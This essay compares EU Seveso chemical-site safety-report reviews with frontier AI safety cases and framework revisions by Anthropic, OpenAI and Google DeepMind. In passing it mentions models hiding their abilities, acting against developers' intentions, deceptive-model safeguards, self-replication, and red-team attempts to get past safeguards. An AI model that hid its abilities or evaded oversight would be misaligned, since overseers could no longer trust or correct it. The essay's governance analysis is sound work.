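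The developer starts with one overall claim about a particular model and use, such as "offering this model to the public is very unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe". It splits the claim into smaller ones that it can check. For hacking, it might claim that the model cannot carry out a serious attack, or that it can but the safeguards stop people from using it that way. The developer then supports each smaller claim with evidence from tests, experts or records of use, and writes down its assumptions. Under a rule that required this for every release, the developer could start from its previous case but would have to show that each part still held for the new model.

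*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that companies build safety cases into their frameworks and use each to improve the other. A framework might specify what every case has to show, for instance, and if a company could not complete a case with the framework's tests, that would be a sign that the framework needs work. The paper adds that leading scientists had backed the use of safety cases before deployment, but no frontier company had published one as of January 2025.

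Supporters of the Seveso design can reply that triggers already cover most releases. The Model Report that the Code requires before a release is close to a safety case. A strict per-release rule would mainly add a duty to review the framework again, and for a model like Gemini 4 Neon the framework might need no changes.

Time is a bigger problem. According to its preview announcement, OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol and its safeguards. If a full safety case takes three weeks and a company releases a flagship every 35 days, its safety team has two weeks left for everything else. The company can hire a second team, but outside testers may not be able to keep up. Transformer reported that AISI never properly tested the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the outside evidence was about a version that OpenAI had since changed. More frequent releases would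 make this more common.

It is also unclear whether anyone can write a complete safety case yet. Experts surveyed for *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* thought convincing cases would be possible for some catastrophic risks, but that comprehensive ones were unlikely for at least four years. They also disagreed about how much priority to give safety cases, and some would have put transparency first. If comprehensive cases are that far off, a law that required one before every release would either stop releases or, more likely, lead regulators to accept incomplete cases.

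### Claims that a company keeps measuring

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases for frontier AI, which link each case's claims to things the company measures regularly, so that a bad result shows which claims are in doubt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* has since set out a version called the "continuous-evolution pattern". It relies on safety performance indicators linked to claims, limits that trigger an alert, controls for undoing an update, and dated evidence that people can trace back to earlier versions of the system.

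Some companies already do part of what continuous review requires. The Future of Life Institute describes how Google runs regular early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds set in advance, and adjusts the evaluations' frequency or sensitivity as its models progress faster. A dynamic safety case also links each alert to a particular claim.

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March 2027 and claims in its safety case that the model cannot complete an attack on a small company network without human help. The evidence is ten runs of a 32-step attack on a simulated network like "The Last Ones". The model completed 12 steps on average and never finished.

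Ten failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6% chance of failing ten in a row (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The company therefore uses the average number of steps completed as its indicator, since that number rises before the first complete attack. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and finished in three of ten attempts, while the next best model at the time averaged 16 and never finished. The company uses these results to set its limit at 16. It repeats the ten runs every month, using the best publicly available prompts and tools each time.

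| Date | Average steps out of 32 | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | 12 | Release |
| 1 April | 12 | Nothing new |
| 3 May | 13 | Somebody publishes better prompts |
| 1 June | 19 | An outside developer releases a free program that lets several copies of the model share notes |

On 1 June the indicator crosses the limit. No run has reached the last step, so the claim is not yet false, but the margin that supported it is gone. The alert marks the claim as unsupported, and also marks the overall claim that depends on it, that the model is safe to offer to the public. The next day the team repeats the runs to rule out chance or a faulty test, and gets 18.

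The company then carries out the plan it made in February. Within a week it blocks requests that look like network attacks, except from customers whose identity it has checked. It can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be used for attacks, so it has to argue that its safeguards prevent this. That requires different evidence, such as a test in which outside experts spend two weeks trying to get past the safeguards. If the experts succeed, the restrictions stay. Otherwise, the company lifts some of them and starts to track a new indicator, the share of attempts that get through.

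Under the Code's six-monthly rule, the company's next update would be due on 1 September, three months after the alert, and the company might try to claim the exception for unchanged models. The Code's duty to update earlier depends on somebody noticing the problem, and a monthly indicator ensures that someone checks every month.

Something like continuous review has worked on a small scale. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. According to the release notes, the new version was only meant to improve the length of the model's answers, so it probably wouldn't have seemed to need a review.

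The method works less well for jumps between models. If a company had tracked Sol's progress on Zero Energy, the indicator might have stayed low all summer, and then Astra would have passed the limit all at once. An alert threshold gives an early warning only if the ability grows slowly enough for some measurement to fall between the threshold and the limit. A company therefore still needs a full assessment before it releases a new model.

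### What a fixed date still adds

Constant checking takes staff time, and people can get used to it. If a company tracks 40 indicators every month and each has a 2% chance of crossing its limit by accident, it will get about ten false alarms a year (40 × 12 × 0.02 = 9.6). After the first few, the team will be tempted to rerun the test until it passes. Beals had a similar worry that the living safety report for chemical sites would turn into bureaucracy. No one seems to have measured what a dynamic safety case for a frontier model would cost, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is. A company could limit it by tracking only the few indicators tied to the most important claims, though it would then learn less.

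Indicators also cover only what somebody chose to measure. The French list of 11 points had nothing on smoke until the Lubrizol fire, and a set of 40 indicators will have gaps too. No alert will reveal that an indicator is missing, so people have to check periodically for gaps. They are unlikely to do that without a set date, because nothing will have happened to prompt them.

Comparing each version with the one before it has the same weakness as the Italian chlorine limit, which an operator could meet year after year while adding 2 tonnes at a time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes claims that a new version is about as safe as the last. Suppose a company accepts a new version if it is at most 5% more likely than its predecessor to give dangerous help. After ten releases, roughly a year's worth, the model could be 63% more likely to do so than the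 original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every release had passed. A yearly review would easily find this if the reviewers compared the current model with the one from a year ago instead of last month's.

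## Whether operators recognise the changes that call for a review

A yearly comparison with last year's model only requires somebody to keep to a schedule. Under most of the other duties described so far, the company that wrote the safety document has to notice that something has changed, decide that the change matters, and then pay for the review. This applies both to a chemical operator with a new valve and to an AI company deciding whether a new version counts as "substantially modified". Even a rule that requires a safety case at every release needs somebody to decide what a release is.

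For more than twenty years, the European Union has been able to answer, in part, how often companies recognise the changes that call for a review.

### What the EU asks its member states

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 July 2002 concerning the questionnaire* (2002) required each government to report how many of its upper-tier sites had last updated their safety reports in 2005, 2004, 2003 or earlier, and for how many it did not know the date. Governments could also report the same breakdown for sites where the operator had reviewed the report and decided not to revise it.

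Together, the two answers would have distinguished sites where someone had checked and found nothing to change from sites where no one had checked. They still could not have identified every breach of the five-year limit. On 31 December 2005, the date of the count, a report last updated in 2002 was three or four years old and legal, but it was grouped with reports from 1999.

The 2012–2014 questionnaire no longer covered safety reports. Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports on the implementation* (2017), written for the Commission, goes through its seven questions, none of which is about them. The Commission nevertheless concluded that operators were "complying to a large extent" with the requirements on safety reports, according to the text in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2017)665* (2017), but it offered no figure. Inspectors may well have given it that impression,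 but the conclusion is weak evidence about updates.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014) repeated the question under the Seveso III Directive, asking whether all safety reports had "been updated in the course of the previous five years" and, if not, how many sites "for which this was required" had not updated theirs.

This question is about updates, but the five-year duty is to review. Suppose an operator last changed its report in 2014, reviewed it thoroughly in 2019 and found that it needed no changes. A civil servant filling in the form for 2022 could count the site as late, because the report had not changed for eight years, or leave it out, because no update was required. Another operator might have corrected two pages about its solvent store in 2021 but not looked at the other chapters since 2012. That site would probably not be counted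 as late. The total could therefore be too high or too low, and two countries with identical sites could report different numbers.

All 27 member states submitted reports for 2019–2022. The European Commission's summary of them, *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), covers emergency plans, information for the public, inspections and prohibitions, but gives no figure for safety reports that operators had failed to update. Perhaps nearly every government answered that there was no problem and the Commission saw nothing worth reporting, but readers can't tell from the summary.

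The new form, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/113* (2025), still asks how many upper-tier sites have not updated their report "within the five years", for the period from 2023 to 2026. Governments must answer by 30 September 2027. The form has no equivalent of the optional question from 2002.

None of these forms records how many operators reviewed their report because of a modification, or how many should have and did not. The second number would be hard to get, since an authority would have to know about changes that operators had not told it about. The best substitute is probably the number of inspections that found a tank, a process or a staffing arrangement missing from the report. Inspectors must already check that the report reflects conditions at the site, so they have this information, but the new form records only how many sites went without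 a required inspection.

### How well a fixed date is kept

The closest figure to a compliance rate for a duty with a deadline is for emergency plans, which must be tested every three years. The European Commission reports that in 2022, 21% of the public authorities' plans for the areas around upper-tier sites had gone more than three years without a test. That is roughly 900 plans, since there are about 4,750 upper-tier sites and nearly all have or need a plan.

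The Commission describes the 79% as a drop from 2015–2018, although the figure for that period was 77%. The two percentages probably have different bases. The earlier figure seems to be a share of all 5,090 upper-tier sites at the time, of which only about 91% had a plan. If so, authorities had tested about 85% of the plans that existed (0.77 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.85), and the fall to 79% is real.

Governments mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic. That is reasonable for 2020 and 2021, when few people wanted to bring fire crews, police and hospital staff together for an exercise. Others cited a lack of staff or money, or said they had not received the information they needed for the plan. But the pandemic can't explain why plans went untested in earlier years. If the reading above is correct, about 15% of existing plans went untested in 2015–2018. Amec Foster Wheeler put the share of plans tested in 2012–2014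 at 75%, with large differences between countries.

Even with a clear deadline and the Commission keeping count, about one plan in six or seven was not tested on time in ordinary years, and one in five during a pandemic. It would be rash to apply those rates to safety reports. Reviews may be easier to do on time, because an operator can review its own report without asking anybody, while an authority testing a plan has to get several emergency services to turn out on the same day. But an operator has more reason to delay, because a review may show that it needs to buy new equipment, while the authority has little to fear from a test.

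The figures show that missed dates are easy to count. A county that last held an exercise in 2018 knows it is late, and so does the ministry that collects the numbers. But a site manager who approved a different kind of valve in 2018 and never considered whether it called for a review would not know of any missed review to report.

Inspections should catch some of the changes that managers miss. In 2019–2022, inspectors visited an average of 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period. The directive allows less frequent visits to the rest because their inspection programmes were based on an appraisal of their hazards. But at up to about a third of sites, more than a year could pass before an inspector saw a change that the operator had failed to recognise.

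### Operators and inspectors disagree

F-Seveso's *Study of the effectiveness of the Seveso II Directive* (2008), which a European research network carried out for the Commission, surveyed people in the Seveso system. Of the respondents, 97% thought that the necessary updates were made whenever there was a significant change, periodically and after inspections.

That is almost certainly too optimistic. Of the 156 completed questionnaires, 103 came from industry, and respondents had signed up to take part. Two thirds of the companies belonged to multinationals, where a corporate safety manager often answered for several sites. These managers know the company's procedure but may not know about a change a fitter made at the weekend. The question also didn't test whether managers recognise which changes are significant. A manager who updates the report at every change he considers significant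 can truthfully agree, even if he considers few changes significant.

Only 24% of industry respondents had no difficulty linking the consequences of accident scenarios to the protective measures at their site. An engineer who can't tell which scenario a valve protects against is unlikely to realise that replacing it matters. And 35% of industry respondents thought the major-accident prevention policy did not resolve possible conflicts between production and safety. A review that delays a restart creates such a conflict.

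Regulators gave a different account in *The Role of Safety Reports in Preventing Accidents* (Gilbert, Aho and colleagues, 2012). The paper draws on 18 questionnaire answers, mostly from the authorities that examine safety reports and inspect sites, and on a three-day seminar for inspectors in Finland. Most respondents thought that companies normally treat the safety report as an independent document, outside the management system and updated separately. Ireland, France and Austria were exceptions. The British answer was that many companies still regarded the report as a "one off exercise", although the regulator wanted a living document. Zuzana Machatova, describing the Czech experience, called it a "dead document" that companies prepare once and do not keep up to date.

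This suggests that a company can miss a review even if it always follows a good procedure for approving changes, because the procedure may leave out the safety report. Beals wanted companies in Britain to ask about the safety report before they approve a change.

Using consultants can make it harder for operators to recognise when a change calls for a review. The people who later change the plant may not have written, or even read, the part of the report that their change makes untrue. In the F-Seveso survey, 63% of respondents reported that consultants prepared safety reports, often alongside the operator's own staff. Dagmar Dräger, from the German state of Hessen, told the seminar that consultants' reports were usually well structured and complete, but that operators felt less ownership of them and maintained them too little. Claes Petersén, a speaker from Sweden, made a similar point about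 the learning that a company loses.

Eighteen answers are too few for statistics, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge, and inspectors probably remember bad reports better than good ones. The survey also predates the current directive. Still, 16 of 17 respondents thought that the safety report improved safety, so they were not critics of the system. At the seminar, however, the statement with the most votes on one poster was that safety reports are written for the authorities.

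### Three changes that nobody properly assessed

Accident investigations supply what surveys cannot, the history of one particular change from the day somebody made it.

On 27 March 1974 staff at the Nypro works at Flixborough, in the north of England, found a crack in the fifth of six large reactors. Hot cyclohexane, a highly flammable liquid, flowed under pressure from each reactor to the next. The staff removed the cracked reactor, joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, and had the plant running again within days. The openings on the reactors were 28 inches wide, but the pipe they had was 20 inches. The reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed bends, and the staff connected it with a flexible bellows at each end.

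The Court of Inquiry, which reported in 1975, found that the staff had checked whether the pipe could carry the flow and whether a straight pipe of that size could hold the pressure. Nobody worked out what the pressure would do to a bent pipe between two bellows. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The company had not yet replaced its works engineer, who had left, and nobody who remained had the training to see that there was an engineering problem. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the cloud of cyclohexane that escaped exploded and killed 28 people.

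Britain had no safety report rule in 1974. If it had, Nypro would have had to ask whether the change could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. Everybody on site knew that a reactor was missing, but the staff thought they were doing a plumbing job and might honestly have answered no.

The change at the Humber refinery, run by Conoco (later ConocoPhillips), was much smaller. Deposits were blocking equipment in a gas-processing unit, so the refinery began injecting water into a pipe to wash them away. The original design had no injection point there. The water gradually stripped the protective layer from the inside of a bend just downstream, and the steel wall thinned. On 16 April 2001, about 20 years after the unit started up, the bend burst and the escaping gas exploded. Nobody died, partly because it was Easter Monday and far fewer people than usual were at work. HSE's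 investigators criticised both how the refinery had handled the change and its pipework inspections, which had missed the thinning.

Here the modification looked like maintenance. It added no dangerous substance, only water, and it solved a problem.

At Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, the change was in a catalyst that the company bought in, a solid material that speeds up the reaction. On 3 June 2014 workers were restarting a unit after replacing the catalyst. They prepared the new one by warming it while running ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon, over it. Shell believed that the two did not react, but they did. The heat and pressure ran out of control, and explosions threw debris hundreds of metres. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2015 report, Shell's belief dated from tests it ran in the 1970s with an earlier catalyst. The catalyst's composition had since changed,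 and Shell had not tested the assumption again.

Replacing a spent catalyst is routine. A purchasing department would see the same product category from an approved supplier, and the change might not appear in a modification log. Only somebody who remembered that part of the safety analysis relied on an old experiment with a slightly different material would have seen that the difference mattered. A list of conditions like the one AI companies are expected to write under the EU's Code of Practice might have helped, but only if somebody had thought "the catalyst does not react with ethylbenzene" was doubtful enough to write down.

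In all three cases, staff knew about the change (the new pipe, the water or the new catalyst) but missed its connection to the hazard. Seeing that connection takes more knowledge than noticing the change.

A fixed review date would have made no difference at Flixborough, where the pipe lasted two months. The other two hazards existed long enough to go through several five-year reviews, but whether those reviews would have caught them depends on the reviewer's method. A reviewer who listed the modifications since the last review, as point 7 of the French notice requires, would have found the water injection once at most, because later reviews would have treated it as part of the existing plant. To catch either hazard in a later review, a team would have had to redo the original risk analysis, as Ineris recommends, and ask whether each assumption was still true.

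These three accidents cannot show how often operators miss such changes, because they were chosen as cases where a missed change played a part. A large refinery may make hundreds of small changes a year, and boards of inquiry do not report on those that engineers assess correctly, or assess badly without causing an accident.

### When an AI company decides that no report is due

Outsiders can follow the release of an AI model much more easily than a change of catalyst, because the company announces the release. They can see at once whether a safety report came with it, and they have sometimes objected when none did.

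OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally describes its safety tests of a new model. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In May, when the model was about to reach ChatGPT users, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's work on safety systems, wrote that GPT-4.1 brought no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, for which OpenAI had published a card.

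The idea behind this is sound. If the company has shown that a stronger model cannot help somebody build a biological weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. The EU's Code of Practice now has a similar exception.

OpenAI compares a new model with the strongest one it has, but many customers were moving to GPT-4.1 from an older model, GPT-4o. For them the change was considerable, because GPT-4.1 was better at programming and could take in about a million tokens at once, roughly eight times as many as GPT-4o. Under the Seveso directive, an operator compares a site with its own state before the change, so a chemical company adding a second chlorine tank could not skip the review on the grounds that it already ran a bigger depot elsewhere.

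A new model can also differ from earlier ones in ways other than intelligence. Within days of the release, SplxAI, a security-testing company, reported that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. The researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o after both were trained further on insecure code. These findings suggest that there was something to report, though neither shows that GPT-4.1 was dangerous in normal use, and the second concerns a model that someone has deliberately altered.

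California's law would now take part of this decision away from the company. Like New York's, it sets a threshold for the computing power used in training, so a developer can't avoid a transparency report by arguing that a new model above the threshold is less capable than its best one. (OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so it is unclear whether that model would be above the threshold.) The threshold has the same advantage as the numerical tests for chlorine, and the same weakness, because a model below it could still behave worse than the one it replaces.

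Google's dispute was about timing. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its version of the same document, 22 days later, on 16 April. People were already using the model when TechCrunch asked about the delay. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Seveso has no such trial period for operators, even at a site that crosses a threshold for only a few months.

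Companies also miss dates. In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed one round of tests three days later than the three-month interval in its safety framework allowed. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, and the delay probably made no difference to safety. The revised framework it published at the same time lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic could measure the delay because the framework set a fixed interval. If the framework had asked for new tests "when capabilities change significantly", the company might never have known that it was late.

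The first prominent complaint under California's SB 53 concerned the meaning of a company's own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model to reach the "High" level for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them, breaking its duty under SB 53 to follow the framework.

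OpenAI disputed this. According to Fortune, the company argued that those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to work alone over long periods, and that its tests did not indicate such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

Unlike Nypro and Shell, OpenAI noticed the change, measured it and published the result. The dispute was about what the change required OpenAI to do under a sentence that the company had written and was now interpreting. Chemical operators have similar disputes with inspectors over the word "significant", but they did not write the directive. California could reduce such disputes by asking companies to include worked examples of changes that trigger each duty, as HSE's guide does for chemical sites.

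Companies sometimes update a document when no new model requires it, as OpenAI did for its always-on agents. The disputes are a biased sample, as accident reports are, because journalists rarely write about a system card that was published on time.

For AI, a regulator or research group could work out the rate by matching public release dates against public safety reports and counting the releases that had no report or a late one. Nobody can do this for changes to valves and catalysts at chemical plants. But the count would cover only the changes that companies announce. It would miss small adjustments that solve a problem for the product team, such as a longer time limit, a relaxed filter or a new connection to another service, and these most resemble the water injection at the Humber refinery.

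## Who judges the updated plan, and against what standard

The operator of a chemical site writes and updates its own safety report, but the directive sets the standard. It requires the operator to take all necessary measures, and a competent authority examines the report against that requirement. An AI company, by contrast, can change the thresholds at which it has promised to act when it revises its safety framework.

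On the French risk grid, for example, an operator whose accident scenario falls in an unacceptable square can add safety equipment or show that the accident is less likely than it had assumed, but it cannot change the square's boundaries. An AI company whose model nears a threshold can add safeguards, argue about the test results, or change the threshold.

### How Irish inspectors accept or reject a report

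The directive lets each country decide how to examine safety reports. Irish inspectors work through 42 criteria, which the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) divides into five groups: site description, prevention policy and management system, accident prediction, technical measures, and emergency response.

Each criterion has one, two or three stars. Failing a one-star criterion is an omission, failing a two-star one could be a significant omission, and failing a three-star one could be a serious deficiency. Eighteen criteria have three stars, including those that require the operator to show that it has identified all potential major accidents, that the risks are sufficiently low, and that the site has procedures for managing change. The authority can reject a report for a single serious deficiency or for several significant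 omissions together.

The authority gives its first conclusion within four months, either accepting the report "at this time" or listing what is missing. If something is missing, the operator has one opportunity to supply it, normally within a month, and the authority then decides within two more months. If the report still fails, the operator has to write a new one and the process starts again. A full round can therefore take about seven months.

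Suppose the chlorine site's report assumes that a valve stops any hose leak within one minute, but the operator has no test records for the valve. When the inspector asks for evidence, the operator can only justify assuming ten minutes. The predicted cloud now reaches further, so the operator has to show that the risk is still low enough or add protection. The operator can change any figure in the report, but it still has to meet the same standard.

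The assessor still has a lot of discretion. Before going through the criteria, they decide how much proof the site needs. The star system also isn't entirely consistent. The criterion on using appropriate information to model accidents has only two stars, yet the guidance gives failure to meet it as an example of what would almost always be a serious deficiency.

Irish operators must wait for a positive conclusion before they start building or running a new upper-tier site, or increase their stock to the upper-tier level. The directive requires operators only to inform the authority in advance, a gap that Ireland has closed for these sites.

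### Where the check on chemical sites is weak

Irish assessors apply only some of the 42 criteria at a five-year review. The operator highlights its changes in a log, and the assessor chooses the criteria under the authority's current policy. In 2016 that policy called for a review of the accident predictions. Assessors also follow up on safety measures that the operator promised in its last report but never carried out. If a site has changed so much that the operator cannot draw up a log, the authority treats the report as new and assesses all of it.

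This saves time, but it relies on the operator's log. An inspector reading only the highlighted pages would probably miss a valve that somebody replaced without recording it. Acceptance means the operator has made its case on paper. The authority tests that case in later inspections.

Only about 65% of upper-tier sites get such an inspection every year. Several countries told the European Commission that the pandemic had made visits less frequent in 2019–2022. However, the share of lower-tier sites that inspectors visited at least once every three years rose from 65% in the previous period to 86%.

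The 67 prohibitions for serious deficiencies in those four years covered 0.6% of all Seveso sites, or about 17 a year, and 18 of the 27 member states reported none. The figures are consistent with most sites being safe enough not to need one, with operators fixing problems once an inspector threatens to close them, and with some authorities being reluctant to shut down a large employer.

The standard is vague. "All necessary measures" does not specify how many gas detectors an operator must install, and two inspectors could disagree about what it requires. But the authority decides, subject to appeal, and it can return to the same site the following year and apply the same standard.

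### How three companies have revised their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each rewritten their frameworks as their models improved. The table shows eight of the main revisions, with the model or report closest to each one.

| Revision | Stated reason | Timing | What became stricter | What became looser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | A more flexible approach, after a year's experience | 7 days before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three, and no tests fixed in advance |
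| Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | Lessons from outside experts and from using the first version | 1 day before the general release of Gemini 2.0 | Recommended security levels, and a section on deceptive models | Google may make its adoption of the measures depend on other companies |
| OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025 | Sharper focus on the most important risks | 1 day before o3 and o4-mini | New categories for self-replication and for hiding abilities | No more testing for persuasion, and room to respond to rivals |
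| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Insiders add little to the risks in question | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Nothing | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | Further lessons from experts and earlier versions | 8 weeks before Gemini 3 Pro | New threshold for harmful manipulation, and reviews of some internal uses | Nothing obvious |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, and safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone | 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6 | Public Risk Reports every three to six months | The promise to pause now depends on what competitors do |
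| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Better match to the actual threat | 7 weeks before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report | Nothing obvious | Narrower threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Earlier wording proved hard to apply | 7 days before the same cut-off date | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Narrower threshold for automated research, and fewer staff see the full report |

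Four of the eight revisions came eight days or less before the release of a new model. A company that publishes its rules before the release is doing what the Seveso directive requires of an operator planning a modification. But by then it normally has most of the model's test results too, so it can write the rules knowing which ones the model would break. Outsiders cannot tell from the dates whether the results influenced the rules.

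Anthropic's revision of 14 May 2025 changed only one point, in the security requirements for ASL-3, the third of the company's numbered levels of safeguards, which it was about to apply for the first time. The old version required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

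Anthropic's reasoning in the changelog of its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is plausible. The main danger at that level was that many users might get a model without its safeguards, and a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than an employee stealing the model. Anthropic could act on this argument without outside approval, whereas a chemical operator making the same argument about a guard on its chlorine store would have to convince an inspector.

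### OpenAI's revision and its critics

OpenAI presented version 2 of its Preparedness Framework as a tightening. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Reporters focused on the parts OpenAI had removed. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company would no longer specifically test models' ability to persuade people, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that area. OpenAI planned to address persuasion through its terms of service instead, which include restrictions on political campaigning.

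Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. It had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium". Part of this change is only in terminology. Under the old framework, OpenAI scored a model's risk after adding safeguards. Under the new one, it rates what the model can do and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The same model could therefore be "medium" under the old framework and "High" under the new one while posing the same danger to the public.

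The clause about rivals loosens the plan, but with conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met each condition except the public announcement.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an online forum, found the new version clearer and better structured, and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. The Irish guidance is similarly vague about "sufficiently low" risk, but there an inspector outside the company decides whether the risk is low enough.

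Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the framework's scope in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He writes that it covers only named threats that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and that would be either sudden or impossible to remedy. A danger that OpenAI cannot yet measure would fall outside it. Seveso operators, by contrast, have to identify all their major-accident hazards, including those that are hard to model.

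### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the unconditional commitment to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the spirit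 of the policy.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that they all have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

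Chemical companies compete too, and an operator that has to buy a second containment system could make the same complaint about a rival that hasn't bought one. The directive addresses this by applying the same duty to every operator in the European Union. No law sets a similar common standard for AI companies worldwide, so the complaint has more force when they make it, though a company that makes it is still arguing for loosening its own rule.

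The timing made the change harder to accept, because the rewrite replaced the old policy just as one of its thresholds was about to matter. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, called version 3.0 the most significant update so far. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. The old policy allowed Anthropic to revise it, so the company did not break a rule about amendments. But a reader who believed that Anthropic would stop at a certain point had good reason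 to feel misled, because the company gave up the promise in the situation where it was most useful.

In exchange, Anthropic added Risk Reports, which disclose much more than the old policy required. Mowshowitz, who had doubted their value, later wrote that he had been wrong. The reports can also embarrass the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic raised its February risk rating from very low to low after finding that the first report had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models.

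The company also sets its own public safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That may well be a fair grade, but it is a self-assessment against a goal the company chose.

### A threshold that Anthropic redefined twice in five months

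The same policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling means making two years' progress in one. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and triple the efficiency of their methods, which gives them 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective computing power. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the company would need roughly an 81-fold increase in one year.

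In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of overall progress, not the productivity of its researchers. Doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the speed of progress, because experiments also need computing power.

The July revision settled a harder case. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, because other sources of progress were drying up, but AI tools keep it at 9. AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with a world without it, since two years at a factor of 3 give 3 × 3 = 9. But the overall speed has not changed, so under the July text this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a constant speed gives less reason to expect that. The definition is sensible, but it excludes a case that some readers would have counted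 under the earlier wording.

The cut-off date for the August Risk Report, 15 July, came a week later. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed about the risk but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted that a company whose model crossed a threshold harmlessly would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to make them strict. But he thinks the bar for doing so is too low, especially when the company is responding to an imminent event.

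Anthropic's next step partly contradicts him. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the declaration could have relied on that conclusion and waited.

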